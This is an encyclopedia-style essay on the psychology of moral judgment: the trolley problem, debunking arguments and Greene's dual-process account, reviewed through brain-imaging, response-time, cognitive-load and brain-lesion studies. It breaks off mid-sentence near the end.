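# The psychology of moral judgment and confidence in moral knowledge

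## How a finding about the mind could bear on moral knowledge

A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act, a person or a policy is right, wrong, good or bad. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how people make these judgments, using questionnaires, reaction times, brain scans and the answers of patients with brain damage. This work has grown quickly since about 2000, and philosophers have followed it closely because most people are very confident in some of their moral judgments and regard them as knowledge. If an experiment shows what causes such a judgment, should the person who holds it trust it less?

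Some findings about how people form moral judgments clearly give reason to doubt those judgments. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* (Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018) gives the example of someone who judges what other people do purely by their race. A magistrate who discovered this habit in herself would have to review her past sentences. But every belief has a cause, so having a cause can't by itself be a reason for doubt. It is harder to say which causes should worry us, and much of the debate about that has focused on two imaginary railway accidents.

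### The switch and the footbridge

The first version comes from Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Whoever is on the chosen track will die. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot, and so save five hostages, only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet Foot expected readers to say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, and to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man.

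Foot's explanation was that duties not to injure people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge, however, would injure one person in order to help others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), and added a case in which a man could save the five by shoving somebody into the trolley's path. Her later article, *The Trolley Problem* (1985), presents the two cases in the form that psychologists took up. In the switch case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. In the footbridge case, the trolley is heading under a bridge toward the five, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off the bridge into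 its path, which will kill him but save them.

Replacing the driver with a passer-by mattered because a passer-by who does nothing merely fails to save the five men, whereas a driver who does nothing runs them over. If killing one person were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the switch alone, and Thomson thought it clear that he need not. But everyone to whom Thomson put the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be wrong. Thomson explained the difference by appealing to rights. Both agents turn a threat to five people into a threat to one, but shoving a man infringes one of his rights even if he comes to no harm, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

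Not everyone gives the same answers to these cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, who saw pictures of each case and chose what the man in the picture should do. Averaged by country, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one man in the switch case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case. The visitors had selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so 51 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people worldwide support pushing. But in all 42 countries, more visitors supported the switch than the push. Bago and colleagues, whose multi-laboratory study is discussed in the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, found the same ordering in 45 countries.

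Professional philosophers split more sharply. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put both cases to an international sample of English-speaking philosophers. Of the respondents, 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards throwing the switch and 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards leaving it. In the other case, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. Many of the rest gave some other answer.

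### Verdicts as evidence

Most people who hear the footbridge case feel that the push is wrong without working out an answer. A moral intuition, as the term is used here, is a verdict like this, or a pull towards one, that arises without conscious reasoning. People can have a firm intuition and no idea what principle lies behind it. Foot remarked on this, and Thomson admitted that she did not find it clear why morality should permit redirecting a threat but forbid creating a new one. She kept the principle anyway, partly because it matched intuition about which acts are permissible.

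This way of arguing is called reflective equilibrium, and the philosopher John Rawls gave the classic statement of it in 1971. One starts with verdicts about cases, looks for general principles that would account for them, and then adjusts both until they fit together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, someone defending a principle that conflicts with a verdict can show that the principle does not really have the awkward implication, amend the principle, accept the awkward result, or argue that the verdict comes from some confusion or distortion. Psychology is relevant to this last option. On a common reading of the method, intuitions play the part in ethics that observations play in science, so evidence that an intuition is distorted is a reason to re-examine it, just as a scientist would recheck her observations after learning that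 her microscope had a cracked lens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* records a long-standing objection that reflective equilibrium is conservative. Because the method begins from what people already think, it may end up making their prejudices more consistent instead of correcting them. Evidence about where particular moral judgments come from would be one way to answer the objection, since it offers a check on those starting points that doesn't rely on more judgments about trolley cases.

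The two railway cases matter to moral theory because the verdicts on them seem to support rival theories. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Deontology holds that duties and rights can forbid an act even when it would have the best outcome. Suppose a man has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and then finds that he could do slightly more good that day at a food bank. A consequentialist compares the outcomes of the two choices, counting the neighbour's disappointment as one harm among others. A deontologist thinks that the promise itself gives him a duty to help the neighbour, and that a slightly better outcome does not cancel that duty.

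Approving the turn in the switch case is a characteristically consequentialist judgment, meaning one that is easy to justify by the better overall outcome. Refusing to push in the footbridge case is a characteristically deontological judgment, meaning one that is easy to justify by duties or rights. The qualifier "characteristically" is needed because a person's answer to one dilemma is a poor guide to the theory she would accept. Foot and Thomson, for example, both approved of the turn, but neither did so on the ground that only outcomes count.

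### Losing one's grounds

If a psychological finding can undermine a moral belief, it does so by weakening the belief's justification. A belief is justified when the person holding it has good enough grounds for it. For example, a woman who has read the departure board is justified in believing that her train leaves from platform four, but her brother, who guessed correctly, is not. On the usual rough account, moral knowledge is moral belief that is both true and justified, so a person who loses the justification loses the knowledge, even if the belief is true.

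Justification may depend on reliability. A process for forming beliefs is reliable if it mostly yields true ones, as reading an accurate kitchen scale does. If a cook doesn't know that her scale is broken, externalists may say that her beliefs about the weight of the flour are unjustified anyway, while internalists may say that they are justified until she has some sign of the fault. This dispute matters less for someone who has read experiments suggesting that moral judgment is unreliable, because internalists may also count that evidence against her moral beliefs. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane note that many philosophers also require a justified moral judgment to respond to the considerations that bear on the question, so a process that reached true verdicts in some other way would not be enough.

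Evidence that takes away a justification is called a defeater, and the American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose a friend tells you that a restaurant is closed on Mondays. If you walk past on a Monday and see people eating inside, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If you learn instead that your friend was looking at a different restaurant's website, you have an undercutting defeater. You have lost your reason for thinking the restaurant is closed, but you have no evidence that it is open. Pollock's own example, in *Justification and Defeat*, is an object that looks red under red lights. The lighting is no reason to think that the object isn't red, but it means you can't infer that the object is red from how it looks. Defeat can also be partial. Matthew McGrath counts any reduction in how strongly a ground supports a belief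 as defeat, as when you learn that your friend gets such things wrong about one time in five.

### The shape of a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it. The ones that concern moral judgment share a template:

1. Process P produced the judgment.
2. Process P does not track moral truth.
3. So the judgment is unjustified, unless it has other support.

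A way of making moral judgments tracks moral truth if its verdicts vary with what is actually right or wrong, as a working thermometer's reading varies with the temperature. Arguments that use the explanation of a belief to cast doubt on it also appear in disputes about religion, colour, mathematics and much else, as Korman observes in *Debunking arguments*.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fits the template. A man insists that one charity deserves donations more than any other. The next day he takes part in a study of colours, which shows that he reacts very warmly to forest green, and he remembers that the charity's logo is forest green. If his liking for the colour produced his opinion, and if that liking has nothing to do with which charities deserve money, then his opinion is no longer justified. This is undercutting, because the discovery removes his grounds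 for the opinion without showing that it is false. He could restore its justification by finding out how many people the charity helps for each pound it spends.

The clause about other support therefore matters a great deal. Some philosophers think it defeats debunking arguments altogether, because explaining a belief is different from justifying it. A man may think it wrong to tease dogs only because a dog bit him in childhood. He may still have an excellent reason to think so, since the teasing makes dogs suffer. But in ethics, the support for one judgment usually consists of other judgments. If the same doubtful process produced those as well, they can't support it. The encyclopedia's extreme case is a chemical in the water supply that affects every moral judgment a person makes. Someone who learned of it could hardly reassure herself by checking some of her moral opinions against the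 rest.

Experiments can supply the first premise. A researcher might give several hundred people a story about a theft, describing the thief as a local man to a randomly chosen half and as a foreigner to the rest. If the second group condemns the theft more harshly, the thief's origin is affecting their verdicts, even if they deny it. Brain scans can also contribute, though less directly. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane argue that we can learn little about reliability from a description of brain activity until we translate it into psychological terms. Their example is the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which may help a person register abhorrent behaviour as bad but may also be involved in hostility to outsiders. Knowing that it was active is not enough to tell which of these was happening.

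No experiment can supply the second premise by itself. The theft study would show that the thief's origin affects people's verdicts, but the claim that it shouldn't is a moral one. That claim is so easy to accept that one can fail to notice making it. A parallel claim is harder to accept in the footbridge case. Suppose experiments showed that people object to the push because it involves laying hands on the victim. A critic may say that mere bodily contact cannot make a killing worse, but Thomson thought that shoving somebody already infringes his rights. Further data on what influences people's verdicts would not settle that disagreement.

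This also answers a common charge against debunking arguments, that they try to derive an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers usually trace this distinction to David Hume, and the worry is that statements about how things are can never by themselves establish how things should be. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1996 that a person who learns that selfish motives lie behind her opinions about justice still lacks any "normative connection" between the psychology and a conclusion about justice. He was right that a connection is necessary, and the second premise states it explicitly, so people can dispute it. The argument's conclusion is also more modest than the charge implies, since it concerns whether somebody is justified in believing that pushing the man is wrong and leaves open whether pushing him *is* wrong.

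Psychology still matters on this account. We can know without experiments that the wording of a question cannot make an act right. But a person whose moral judgments shifted with the wording would be unlikely to discover this influence by thinking harder about trolley cases.

### How far the doubt could spread

The template can support very different conclusions, depending on how much of moral thought P covers. In its narrow use, it casts doubt on one class of intuitions and does not challenge the others. To argue this way, a debunker must show that P lies behind, say, the refusal to push and does not lie equally behind the verdicts the debunker wants to keep. Several philosophers have made such arguments against deontological intuitions in particular. If they succeed, they strengthen the case for consequentialism by removing the evidence against it.

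Moral scepticism, here the view that nobody has moral knowledge or justified moral beliefs, is a far broader conclusion. To reach it, the debunker needs a process behind moral judgment as a whole, and evolution is the usual candidate. Unlike the narrower critic, the sceptic cannot consistently use the usual defence of the second premise, which is that some influence is morally irrelevant. That claim is itself a moral judgment, and the sceptic holds that no such judgment is justified.

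A person might also keep her moral beliefs but hold them with moral humility, which here means having less confidence in them, and being more ready to revise them, because of evidence that she is fallible. She does not need to know which of her verdicts are faulty. A radiologist who learns that she misreads one scan in twenty has a reason to want a second opinion before somebody operates, but no reason to stop reading scans or to distrust one kind more than another. Humility is easy to confuse with scepticism because both are responses to unreliability, but a modest error rate is enough to justify some humility and nowhere near enough to justify scepticism.

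### From reasoning to intuition

For much of the twentieth century, psychology offered debunkers little evidence. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field in the 1970s and 1980s, presented boys and young men with ambiguous dilemmas, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations into stages of development that ended in reasoning from highly abstract rules. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that a theory of moral development should not rest on male participants alone. Kohlberg's assumption that the participants had reasoned their way to their answers lasted longer. If this is correct, the cause of a verdict is an argument, which one can assess like any other. Many researchers abandoned the assumption around 2000. In "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001), Jonathan Haidt held that people reach moral verdicts in an instant and mostly use reasoning afterwards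 to defend them. Others, taking Noam Chomsky's linguistics as their model, proposed that people apply unconscious moral rules much as they apply the grammar of their native language. These two schools disagreed about emotion but agreed that conscious reasoning plays little part in producing verdicts. Joshua Greene, who with several colleagues began scanning people's brains while they considered trolley dilemmas, thought that it plays a large part, but only in one kind of verdict.

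## Greene's experiments and the dual-process account

Greene was in Princeton's philosophy department when he began this work, and he took his problem from the philosophers. They had long looked for a principle that permits turning the trolley but forbids pushing the man, and someone had found a counterexample to nearly every proposal. One proposal was that the push is wrong because it uses the man as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the man on the side track merely happens to be in the way. Thomson answered this with the loop case, in which the side track curves round and rejoins the main line just before the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man and stops. The turn now uses him as a means, but most people still approve of it.

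Greene asked what causes the two verdicts, setting aside what could justify them. His answer, the dual-process account, is that automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as refusing to push, and controlled reasoning drives characteristically consequentialist ones, such as approving of turning the trolley. This reverses the usual view, which links deontology to Immanuel Kant's emphasis on reason and consequentialism to Hume's and Adam Smith's emphasis on sentiment.

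### How the account works

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene distinguishes emotional processes from "cognitive" ones by their effect on behaviour. An emotional response quickly and automatically inclines a person to act in a particular way, as when the smell of sour milk makes her push the glass away. A "cognitive" process uses representations that don't incline her to do anything in particular. For example, a person sometimes needs to avoid cars and sometimes needs to walk up to one, so it helps if she can think about a car without feeling driven to do either. People rely on these neutral representations when they reason, plan, or hold several facts in mind at once. Greene puts "cognitive" in quotation marks because emotions also involve processing information, which is what the word means in its broader sense.

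When people read the footbridge case and imagine pushing the man, the thought of harming someone in an "up close and personal" way, as Greene puts it, sets off a strong negative response. He suspects that this response is innate. Our ancestors could injure one another long before they could reason abstractly, and they depended on cooperation to survive, so an immediate aversion to such violence would have been useful to them. The thought of throwing a railway switch, which did not exist in their time, produces little or no aversion.

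The reader can also weigh the outcomes, which favors acting in both cases, since one death is better than five. In the switch case, almost nothing conflicts with this reasoning, so most people approve of the turn. In the footbridge case, it conflicts with the aversion, which is usually stronger, so most people reject the push. A reader who approves of the push must override the aversion, which should take effort and time.

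Greene uses two other dilemmas to show what happens when the balance changes. In the crying baby dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. If its parent keeps a hand over its mouth, the baby will suffocate. If the parent lets go, the soldiers will find the villagers and kill everyone, including the baby. The aversion to smothering one's own child is very strong, but so is the case for doing it, because the baby will die anyway. People take a long time to answer and disagree with one another. In the infanticide dilemma, a teenage girl must decide whether to kill her unwanted newborn. This arouses a similar aversion, but the killing would bring no comparable benefit, and all of the participants tested by Greene and his colleagues quickly said that it would be wrong.

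In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), Greene compares this arrangement to a camera with automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and a manual mode. Gut reactions are like the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is like the manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. A photographer can make mistakes in manual mode too, as Greene pointed out in a talk published by Edge, but she can also use it to handle new kinds of problems.

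The analogy makes the division look cleaner than Greene believes it is. He agrees with Hume that every moral judgment probably has some emotional component. But he suspects that the emotion behind deontological judgments works like an alarm, which signals a person to stop, and that the emotion behind consequentialist judgments works more like a currency, which lets her weigh one thing against another.

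### The 2001 brain scans

The first test of these ideas appeared in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, by Greene and colleagues (2001). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, a fairly good indicator of how active each part of the brain is. The signal is too noisy for researchers to learn much from comparing just two dilemmas, so Greene and his colleagues needed many dilemmas like the footbridge case and many like the switch case. To choose them, they had to guess which similarities mattered.

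They called a dilemma personal if the proposed action met three conditions: it could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and the harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. Greene later summed this up in the slogan "me hurt you", where "hurt" stands for the bodily harm, "you" for the particular victim, and "me" for the agent creating the harm rather than just redirecting it. Two coders applied the test, and every moral dilemma that failed it counted as impersonal. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, stealing one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included keeping the money from a lost wallet, voting for a policy that would cause more deaths than its alternatives, and a trolley case.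 Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this trolley case cast the participant as the driver. It was therefore closer to Foot's original than to the switch case, where a passer-by must decide.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Inside the scanner, each student read about sixty dilemmas and pressed a button to mark the proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Around a third of the dilemmas were non-moral and served as a baseline. In one, students judged whether it was appropriate to steer a harvesting machine down the path that would yield twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten. By Berker's estimate, twelve of the twenty non-moral questions had equally obvious answers, which makes them a poor comparison for hard moral choices. Later researchers could easily replace these questions.

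The medial frontal gyrus, posterior cingulate gyrus and angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked with emotion, were more active when the students considered personal dilemmas than when they considered the other two kinds. Areas linked with working memory, in the right middle frontal gyrus and the parietal lobes, were less active. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, except that the difference in the middle frontal gyrus disappeared. Greene and his colleagues also concluded that the processes behind judgments about impersonal moral dilemmas were more like those behind non-moral judgments than those behind judgments about personal dilemmas. In this respect, deciding whether to keep the money from a lost wallet was more like choosing a coupon than like deciding whether to push a man off a bridge.

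Eighteen students is a small sample, but a larger one would not have removed the main difficulty. The dual-process account is about why people reach different verdicts, but the scans compared responses to different stories. If jurors in one trial saw gruesome photographs and acquitted the defendant, while jurors in another heard dull testimony about tax records and convicted, scans would probably show more emotional activity in the first jury. That would not show that emotion produces acquittals, because the photographs would have upset the jurors whichever way they voted. To find out whether emotion affected the verdict, researchers would have to compare jurors who saw the same photographs but voted differently.

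The personal dilemmas raise the same problem. A student who thinks about smothering a baby is likely to be distressed whether or not she ends up approving of it. One would expect greater activity in emotional areas during personal dilemmas if emotion drives people to say no, but also if the stories are upsetting and the verdicts have some other source.

### Problems with the personal dilemmas

The comparison also depended on personal dilemmas being the ones that elicit deontological judgments, but the three conditions do not pick those out. The philosopher Frances Kamm had already described a counterexample. Five people are sitting on a giant lazy Susan, a revolving tray, in the path of a runaway trolley. The only way to save them is to push the tray so that it swings them clear, but it will then strike and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks that one may push it, which is a characteristically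 consequentialist judgment. Yet the dilemma counts as personal, because the push creates a new threat that does serious bodily harm to a particular person.

The conditions also don't match the intuitive sense of "up close". If somebody far away opens a trapdoor under the large man, the act meets all three conditions. Since every personal dilemma involves bodily harm, the category also leaves out lying, promise-breaking and coercion, which matter a great deal to deontologists.

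Some of the items were hardly dilemmas. In one, a young architect considers pushing his despicable boss off a building to get rid of him. Someone who says no has not rejected a consequentialist argument, because the story contains no good one. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers to review the 41 moral dilemmas from the 2001 study. A majority found a choice between a consequentialist and a deontological option in only 15. Berker breaks these down into 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. He appears to have swapped the labels, since by his own count the second experiment used 22 personal and 19 impersonal dilemmas. Either way, the majority found such a choice in fewer than half of the dilemmas in each group.

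Greene and his colleagues originally described their test as a "first cut", and Greene has since called it "clearly wrong". In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), he argues that the dual-process account can still be true, because the claim that an emotional response produces the verdict is separate from any claim about which features of an act trigger that response. He is right that the claims are logically separate, but this doesn't make the 2001 scans good evidence for the account. If the personal dilemmas were a poor sample of the cases that elicit deontological judgments, then we can learn little from brain activity during those dilemmas about where such judgments come from.

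### The response times

The 2001 study did include one comparison between different verdicts on the same class of dilemma. Greene and his colleagues reasoned from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. People are slow to say "green" when the word "red" is printed in green, because they read the word automatically and have to suppress it. If people have an automatic aversion to personal harm, those who approve of such harm should be slow as well. In the second experiment, approving answers to personal dilemmas took 6.8 seconds on average and disapproving answers took 5.0. The impersonal and non-moral dilemmas showed no significant difference.

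The researchers took this as strong evidence that the emotional responses influenced the judgments rather than merely accompanying them. They had anticipated the objection that people are slow to give any unusual answer. Most of the students approved of smothering the crying baby, so approval was the usual answer there, but approving answers to such dilemmas were still slower than the usual disapproving answers to cases like the footbridge.

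But the averages mixed dilemmas that had little in common. Suppose that a hundred people consider the architect's plan, and all of them reject it in 3 seconds. They then split evenly over the footbridge case, where everybody takes 7 seconds. The average approval takes 7 seconds and the average disapproval, across 150 answers, takes about 4.3, even though nobody is slower to approve of an act than others are to disapprove of it. Berker explains that the right method is to find the difference in response time between the two answers for each dilemma, and then average those differences.

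Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2009 and found that the gap in response times came from dilemmas that almost everybody quickly rejected. It vanished when they looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict. Greene accepted the correction, calling the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work", and said that the original response times did not support his account. He maintained that later evidence did, including studies of patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion. Berker, however, counted the failed prediction as evidence against the account.

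### Different verdicts on hard dilemmas

Greene, Nystrom and colleagues made a better comparison in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). They scanned 32 new participants and pooled the results with those of the nine students from the second 2001 experiment. The contrast between personal and impersonal dilemmas was much the same as before, but the larger sample also showed more activity in the amygdala during personal dilemmas.

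The researchers then divided responses to the personal dilemmas by how long they took, treating slow responses as a sign of difficulty. Difficult cases such as the crying baby produced more activity than easy ones such as infanticide in the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers believe detects conflict between competing responses. They also produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the front of the brain that people use in abstract reasoning and self-control. This fits the idea that in hard dilemmas, an aversion conflicts with a calculation. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the function of the anterior cingulate is disputed, as the researchers acknowledged.

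Greene and his colleagues' most important finding was that, within the difficult dilemmas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal lobe were more active when participants gave the consequentialist answer than when they gave the deontological one. This comes much closer to comparing different answers to the same dilemmas. The match is imperfect because they identified difficult cases by how long each response took, so the two kinds of answer may not have come from the same dilemmas in the same proportions. The finding also doesn't show what the extra activity was for. Somebody who approves of smothering the baby may be adding up lives or using self-control to resist a powerful feeling, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is involved in both.

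One result conflicted with the simplest version of the account. Activity in the posterior cingulate, an area that Greene and his colleagues had used as a sign of emotion in 2001, also correlated with consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. In response, they appealed to Hume and suggested that all action must have some emotional basis. Berker objected that the question was about judgment, not action, and that appealing to Hume was risky because he thought the passions drive moral judgment entirely. Greene's contrast between alarms and currencies would explain the result, but Berker could find no evidence for the contrast apart from Greene's report of how the cases feel to him. Berker still thought the imaging results strongly suggested that something like the dual-process account may be true, perhaps in a modified form.

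### Reasoning under load

Brain scans can show that a kind of brain activity accompanies a kind of judgment, but not that it causes the judgment. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong make this point in Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2008), and add that interfering with a process gives better evidence of causation. If controlled reasoning produces consequentialist judgments, then giving people something else to concentrate on should interfere with those judgments but not with deontological ones.

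Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. They use "utilitarian" to mean characteristically consequentialist judgments. Participants answered moral dilemmas while watching a stream of numerals and had to respond whenever a 5 appeared. In a control condition, they answered without the extra task. The researchers focused on dilemmas in which the harmful act had a clear consequentialist justification and on which people reliably disagreed. This kept dilemmas like the one about an architect and his unpleasant boss from distorting the results, and the results did not depend on the distinction between personal and impersonal harm.

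The extra task slowed the consequentialist answers but had no significant effect on the deontological ones, which if anything came slightly faster. The slowing also appeared when the researchers analysed the results dilemma by dilemma. The 2001 response-time finding had not held up under that analysis.

However, participants gave just as many consequentialist answers under load as without it. This is a problem for an account on which two processes compete, because interfering with one should make it less likely to determine the answer, as well as slower. Greene and his colleagues suggested that participants had noticed the interference and tried to overcome it. Roskies and Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this makes sense only if the participants already knew that they wanted to reach a consequentialist answer. The study is good evidence that consequentialist answers require more controlled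 processing than deontological ones, but much weaker evidence that this processing determines which answer a person reaches.

Greene also used the load data to explain why the two kinds of answer had taken equally long. He divided the participants into those who gave many consequentialist answers and those who gave few. Without the extra task, those who gave few were slower to give consequentialist answers than deontological ones, as his account had originally implied, while those who gave many were faster. Combining the two groups could therefore hide a real difference. People who favoured consequentialist answers gave them more quickly, but Greene found no matching relation for deontological answers, so the pattern can't be fully explained by people being slow to give answers that are out of character for them. He proposed that some further process speeds up habitual consequentialists,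 and left it to others to identify it.

Researchers have not always found the effect of load. In a master's thesis at Harvard, Houston (2010) ran four online experiments with three other demanding tasks, and none of the tasks had the predicted effect.

### What makes a push feel worse

After the "me hurt you" test was discredited, Greene still needed to explain why people feel more aversion to the thought of pushing a man than to the thought of throwing a switch. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) proposed that personal force explains the difference. An agent applies personal force when his own muscles generate the force that directly strikes the victim, as when he shoves somebody with his hands or with a stick. A gunman does not apply it, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does a person who opens a trapdoor, because gravity makes the victim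 fall.

Pushing someone off a footbridge also differs from flipping a switch in that the agent stands close to the victim and touches him. To separate these features, the researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of the footbridge case. In every version, a man named Joe can save five workmen by making another workman, wearing a heavy backpack, fall into the trolley's path. Participants said whether this was morally acceptable and rated its acceptability on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

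| How Joe makes the man fall | Joe is near him | Joe touches him | Personal force | Participants | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No | 160 | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 82 | 5.02 |

Touching the man made no significant difference (first two rows), and neither did standing near him (last two rows). The difference between the pole and nearby-switch versions is personal force, and the gap of about one point between them was significant. The yes-or-no answers led to the same conclusions.

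The researchers found the same pattern in a story about a speedboat that has to shed a passenger who cannot swim in order to rescue five drowning people. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "permissible", participants gave an average rating of 2.28 to pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him out with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he tumbled off the back. Personal force made the judgments harsher, but even without it the average participant leaned towards condemning the act.

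A further experiment tested whether personal force matters by itself or only when the agent intends the harm. In one version, Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and accidentally knocks a man to his death on the way. In another, Joe deliberately pushes the man out of his way, and the man also falls to his death. Participants rated the deliberate push 4.98 out of nine on average. The accidental collision and two versions of the loop case, in which Joe applies no personal force, all scored between 5.85 and 6.25, with no significant differences among them. Using a man's body to stop the trolley seemed no worse to participants than killing him as a side effect when Joe only had to throw a switch.

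Greene and his colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas from an earlier study. Personal force again mattered only where the harm was a means to the agent's goal. This time, though, participants rated harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect even without personal force, at 3.58 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale.

In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) calls the theory an approximation and lists several things it doesn't explain. People rate dropping a man through a trapdoor as worse than turning a trolley onto a looped track, even though both use someone as a means without personal force. People also recoil from firing a fake gun at somebody, although pulling a trigger is much more like throwing a switch than like pushing. Greene still knew of no theory that fit the ratings better. He thinks the influence of personal force has consequences for ethics, because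 people don't ordinarily regard such force as morally relevant.

The experiments on personal force used questionnaires and did not measure emotion. They give good evidence that a muscular push affects people's verdicts, but they don't show that it does so by triggering an automatic response that competes with reasoning. Greene had conceded the general point in his reply to McGuire. A single system that weighed both the features of the act and the number of lives saved could, in principle, produce the same verdicts.

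## How the dual-process account has fared in later tests

Since Greene's early studies, researchers have tested the dual-process account with new kinds of experiment and with several groups of brain-damaged patients. The idea that one process is faster than the other did so badly that Greene has dropped it. The studies of patients support his account better, though they also raise problems for it.

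### Quick answers and second thoughts

If people approve of a sacrifice only after reasoning has overridden their first reaction, most of those who approve should object at first. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this prediction in four studies, reported in *The intuitive greater good*. Participants answered each dilemma twice. They first had to give whatever response came to mind, under time pressure and while doing a second task. They then answered again with no time limit and no second task.

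Participants approved of the sacrifice both times in about 74 per cent of cases, refused at first and then approved in about 11 per cent, and refused both times in 10 per cent. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critical review of the dual-process account, reports that 87.5 per cent of the people who ended with a consequentialist answer had already given it the first time.

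Reflection did have some effect in the direction Greene expected. About half of the initial refusals changed to approvals, while few initial approvals changed the other way. The final approval rate was about 85 per cent, far higher than the 51 per cent who chose to push in the 42-country survey, so these dilemmas probably aroused less aversion than the footbridge case does. Reflection might have changed more answers in harder cases.

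Other researchers have hurried or distracted people without asking for a second answer, and their results conflict. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that time pressure made people less willing to approve of a sacrifice. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) found no such effect. The 543 participants who had to answer quickly approved in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for the 559 who had to wait before answering. The difference was not significant, and its direction was the opposite of what Greene's account predicts. A separate experiment with 311 people found no effect of distraction either.

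Trémolière and Bonnefon had people memorise a pattern of dots while deciding whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. A harder pattern made people less likely to kill one to save five, but it made no difference when they could save 500, perhaps because it takes little reasoning to see the point of saving 500 people. Critics have drawn the opposite lesson from the same data, because people's answers depended on the number of lives only when they were distracted or hurried, as if pressure made them more sensitive to outcomes. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) found that distraction made people more likely to choose the consequentialist option in dilemmas where that option required them to act.

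Part of the trouble is that Greene never specified how the two processes compete. If they race independently and the first to finish determines the answer, then, as Quinlan and Cohen explain, the fast process would nearly always win and would have no chance to slow the other one down. If people instead wait for both processes to finish before they answer, a conflict should delay refusals as much as approvals. Greene's original prediction, that only approvals would be slow, needs a more complicated arrangement that he did not describe. Gürçay and Baron, who tracked people's mouse movements as they chose, concluded that both answers are typically available and in conflict, with neither arriving first.

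Greene (2023) accepts much of this in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, conceding that neither process is reliably faster. Both answers come to mind quickly, and people need further processing to decide between them. He adds that comparing five lives with one may not take much deliberation but is still recognisably rational, whereas the feeling that it is wrong to push is harder to defend with reasons. He thinks the best evidence for two distinct processes now comes from patients with brain damage.

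### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

If an emotional response causes refusals, patients who have lost that response should refuse less often. Studying these patients is a better test of the cause than brain scans are.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets that people need for normal emotions, especially social ones. In one dilemma, you belong to a group of ecologists whom terrorists have taken hostage and will kill in the morning. One terrorist offers to let you escape with the group's eight children if you first kill a fellow hostage. The six patients approved of acts like this more often than did healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. According to the review *Comparing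 and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage typically answer much as other people do on moral questions that do not involve seriously injuring somebody, such as whether to cheat on one's taxes.

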